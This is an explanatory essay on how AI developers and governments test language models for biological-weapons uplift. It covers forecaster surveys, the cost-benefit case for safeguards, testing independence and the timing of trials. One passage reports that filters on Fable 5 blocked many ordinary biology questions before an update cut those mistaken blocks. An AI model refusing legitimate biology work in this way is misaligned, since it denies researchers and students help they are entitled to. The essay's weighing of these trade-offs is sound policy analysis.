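Some 2026 system cards rely on comparison with an earlier model. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 stated that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5. This approach reduces testing, but any mistake about the earlier model carries over to the later one. A model that is no better overall could also be better at the specific task a particular user needs help with.

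### What forecasters expected

Even a perfect measurement of laboratory uplift would not show how much that uplift changed the risk of an attack. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried to fill this gap by asking people for their judgement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Before the Active Site results came out, each respondent predicted what share of novices would complete all three core tasks.

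| | Internet only | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it once was. But their median forecasts imply that LLMs would raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. The virologists were arguably closer on the size of the uplift, which is what safety decisions depend on. The groups were small, so both comparisons are uncertain.

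The respondents also estimated the chance that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Three months later, 65 of the respondents took a second survey after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

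Parry and colleagues then asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% of people with LLMs succeeded and 5% of people without them. The median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.7% in this scenario, compared with 0.3% if only 5% of people with LLMs succeeded. FRI describes this difference as a doubling.

This relationship summarizes what 65 people think would be true in a situation that has not occurred. The chance of a year without such an outbreak is 99.7% if the risk is 0.3%, and 99.3% if the risk is 0.7%, so a 2028 without one would be almost no help in deciding which figure was right. The narrower range of answers in the second survey is also weak evidence of accuracy, because the respondents had seen one another's forecasts.

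The doubling is also easy to misread, because the definition of an outbreak includes laboratory accidents. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an accident at 0.2% and the risk of a deliberate attack at 0.1%, and thinks that helping novices affects only attacks. For the total to rise from 0.3% to 0.7%, the risk of an attack has to rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, a five-fold increase.

The forecasters have erred in both directions, so their record does not suggest a simple correction. They expected too much of LLMs in the laboratory, but according to FRI, most forecasters underestimated near-term progress on benchmarks. After they saw the 2025 results, their median prediction for people with LLMs was a 7% success rate if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

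### The costs of each mistake

A company can restrict useful biology because of a danger that turns out to be small, or rely on a skill barrier that has already gone. Let p be the chance that an unrestricted model leads to a catastrophe, L the loss if it does, s the share of that risk that the safeguards remove, and C what they cost. The safeguards are worth having if

p × s × L > C.

If the loss L is 10,000 times the cost of the safeguards, and the safeguards remove half the risk, they are worth having whenever p is above 0.02%, so a company can reasonably act without proof. But the same arithmetic can justify almost any restriction if L is large enough and nobody has to defend their estimate of p, which is a good reason to keep asking for evidence.

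Restricting AI models also hinders legitimate biology work. Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters that blocked many ordinary biology questions. Hindustan Times reports that an update in August cut these mistaken blocks by about 85%, and that in September the company began giving vetted life scientists more access. Vetting probably works better for people at established institutions than for students or amateurs. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that some scientists warn tighter limits could hold back medical breakthroughs. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use, points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information needed to make a weapon is also needed to make an antidote or a vaccine.

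Others argue that waiting for proof that the barrier has gone may mean acting too late. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tests chatbots for AI companies, described one that was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". That would help beginners, who often don't know what to ask, though unlike Relman they might not recognise a good answer. According to SFist, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. That is a stronger claim than "we cannot rule it out", though the companies may have meant their products with safeguards on.

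Joe Torres and Luca Righetti, both senior authors on the Active Site trial, also draw different lessons from it. Torres told Hindustan Times that the findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background. Righetti thinks nobody should dismiss the fact that some novices produced a virus, even a harmless one. Both readings are reasonable, since Torres is talking about how much the models helped and Righetti about how many people succeeded with or without them.

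A company can also loosen filters that are too strict, as Anthropic did within a few months, but nobody can undo an attack. For models that stay on a company's own servers, this favours starting with strict safeguards and relaxing them as evidence comes in. The argument only works if the company reviews its safeguards. A filter that stays too strict for years could delay treatments, and the people who would have benefited are unlikely to know about the delay.

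### Who pays for the tests and who runs them

Developers run most of the tests that bear on their own releases, or choose the outside organisations that run them. OpenAI promises third-party testing only where it thinks a model warrants it and where such testing is "available and feasible", and it may redact what it publishes. Some secrecy is justified, such as keeping the question sets private, but outsiders often see only the company's conclusion and can't tell how much weight it gave to each piece of evidence, including attackers' lack of skill.

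Britain has the largest public alternative. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts government backing for the UK AI Security Institute at £360 million, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for the institute, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The new money would pay for more than 80 trials as expensive as Active Site's, although the institute has many other risks to study. Funding does not guarantee access to models. The institute was the only government body outside the United States that received Mythos for safety testing.

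The same announcement created the AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money. According to the government's description, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will be an independent non-profit. OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up work on vaccines and treatments. The announcement doesn't mention uplift trials, so the lab may reduce the damage from an outbreak without adding to the evidence on whether AI makes one more likely.

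If the lab started testing models, its independence would be open to question. Up to two thirds of its initial support would come from companies whose products it was testing, and those companies could withhold it. The field is small in any case. Zhang, the lead author of the on-screen trial of novices, has worked at OpenAI since June 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the new lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to advise the prime minister on AI, according to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026). These moves show how few of the people who understand these tests have no connection with a developer, though neither is evidence of bias.

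Governments may also be needed for legal reasons. Hindustan Times reports that making components of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. A Microsoft team designed altered DNA sequences to test the screening of DNA orders, but decided against making them after being warned that others might see this as weapons development.

### Trials that take longer than the models last

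Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. In those six months, according to Hindustan Times, four new frontier models with better biological capabilities came out. Models have come out at least as quickly since then. Anthropic published system cards for Opus 4.8 in late May 2026, Fable 5 in June, Opus 5 in late July, Fable 5.1 on 1 September (*System Card*, 2026) and Opus 5.5 later that month. An eight-week trial that started when any of the first four cards was published would still have been running when the next card came out.

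If models are improving, a trial that found a large uplift in 2025 would still be a warning in 2026, but one that found little uplift can't reassure anyone about the newer models.

One solution, proposed by a co-author of Active Site's study, is to run large trials regularly and use benchmarks between them. Deep dives have a role in OpenAI's framework similar to that of the large trials. A single trial can't show how uplift grows as benchmark scores rise, but Active Site plans a follow-up for later in 2026 that would provide a second point for comparison.

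The other solution is to wait. Hindustan Times suggests that a developer whose model makes a large jump in dangerous biological ability could restrict access to it until somebody has measured the uplift, much as Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of its cyber abilities. At Active Site's pace, the wait would be about eight months from the start of the trial to publication. A developer could shorten this by recruiting and training participants before the model was ready and by acting on the results before publishing them, but participants would still need eight weeks in the lab.
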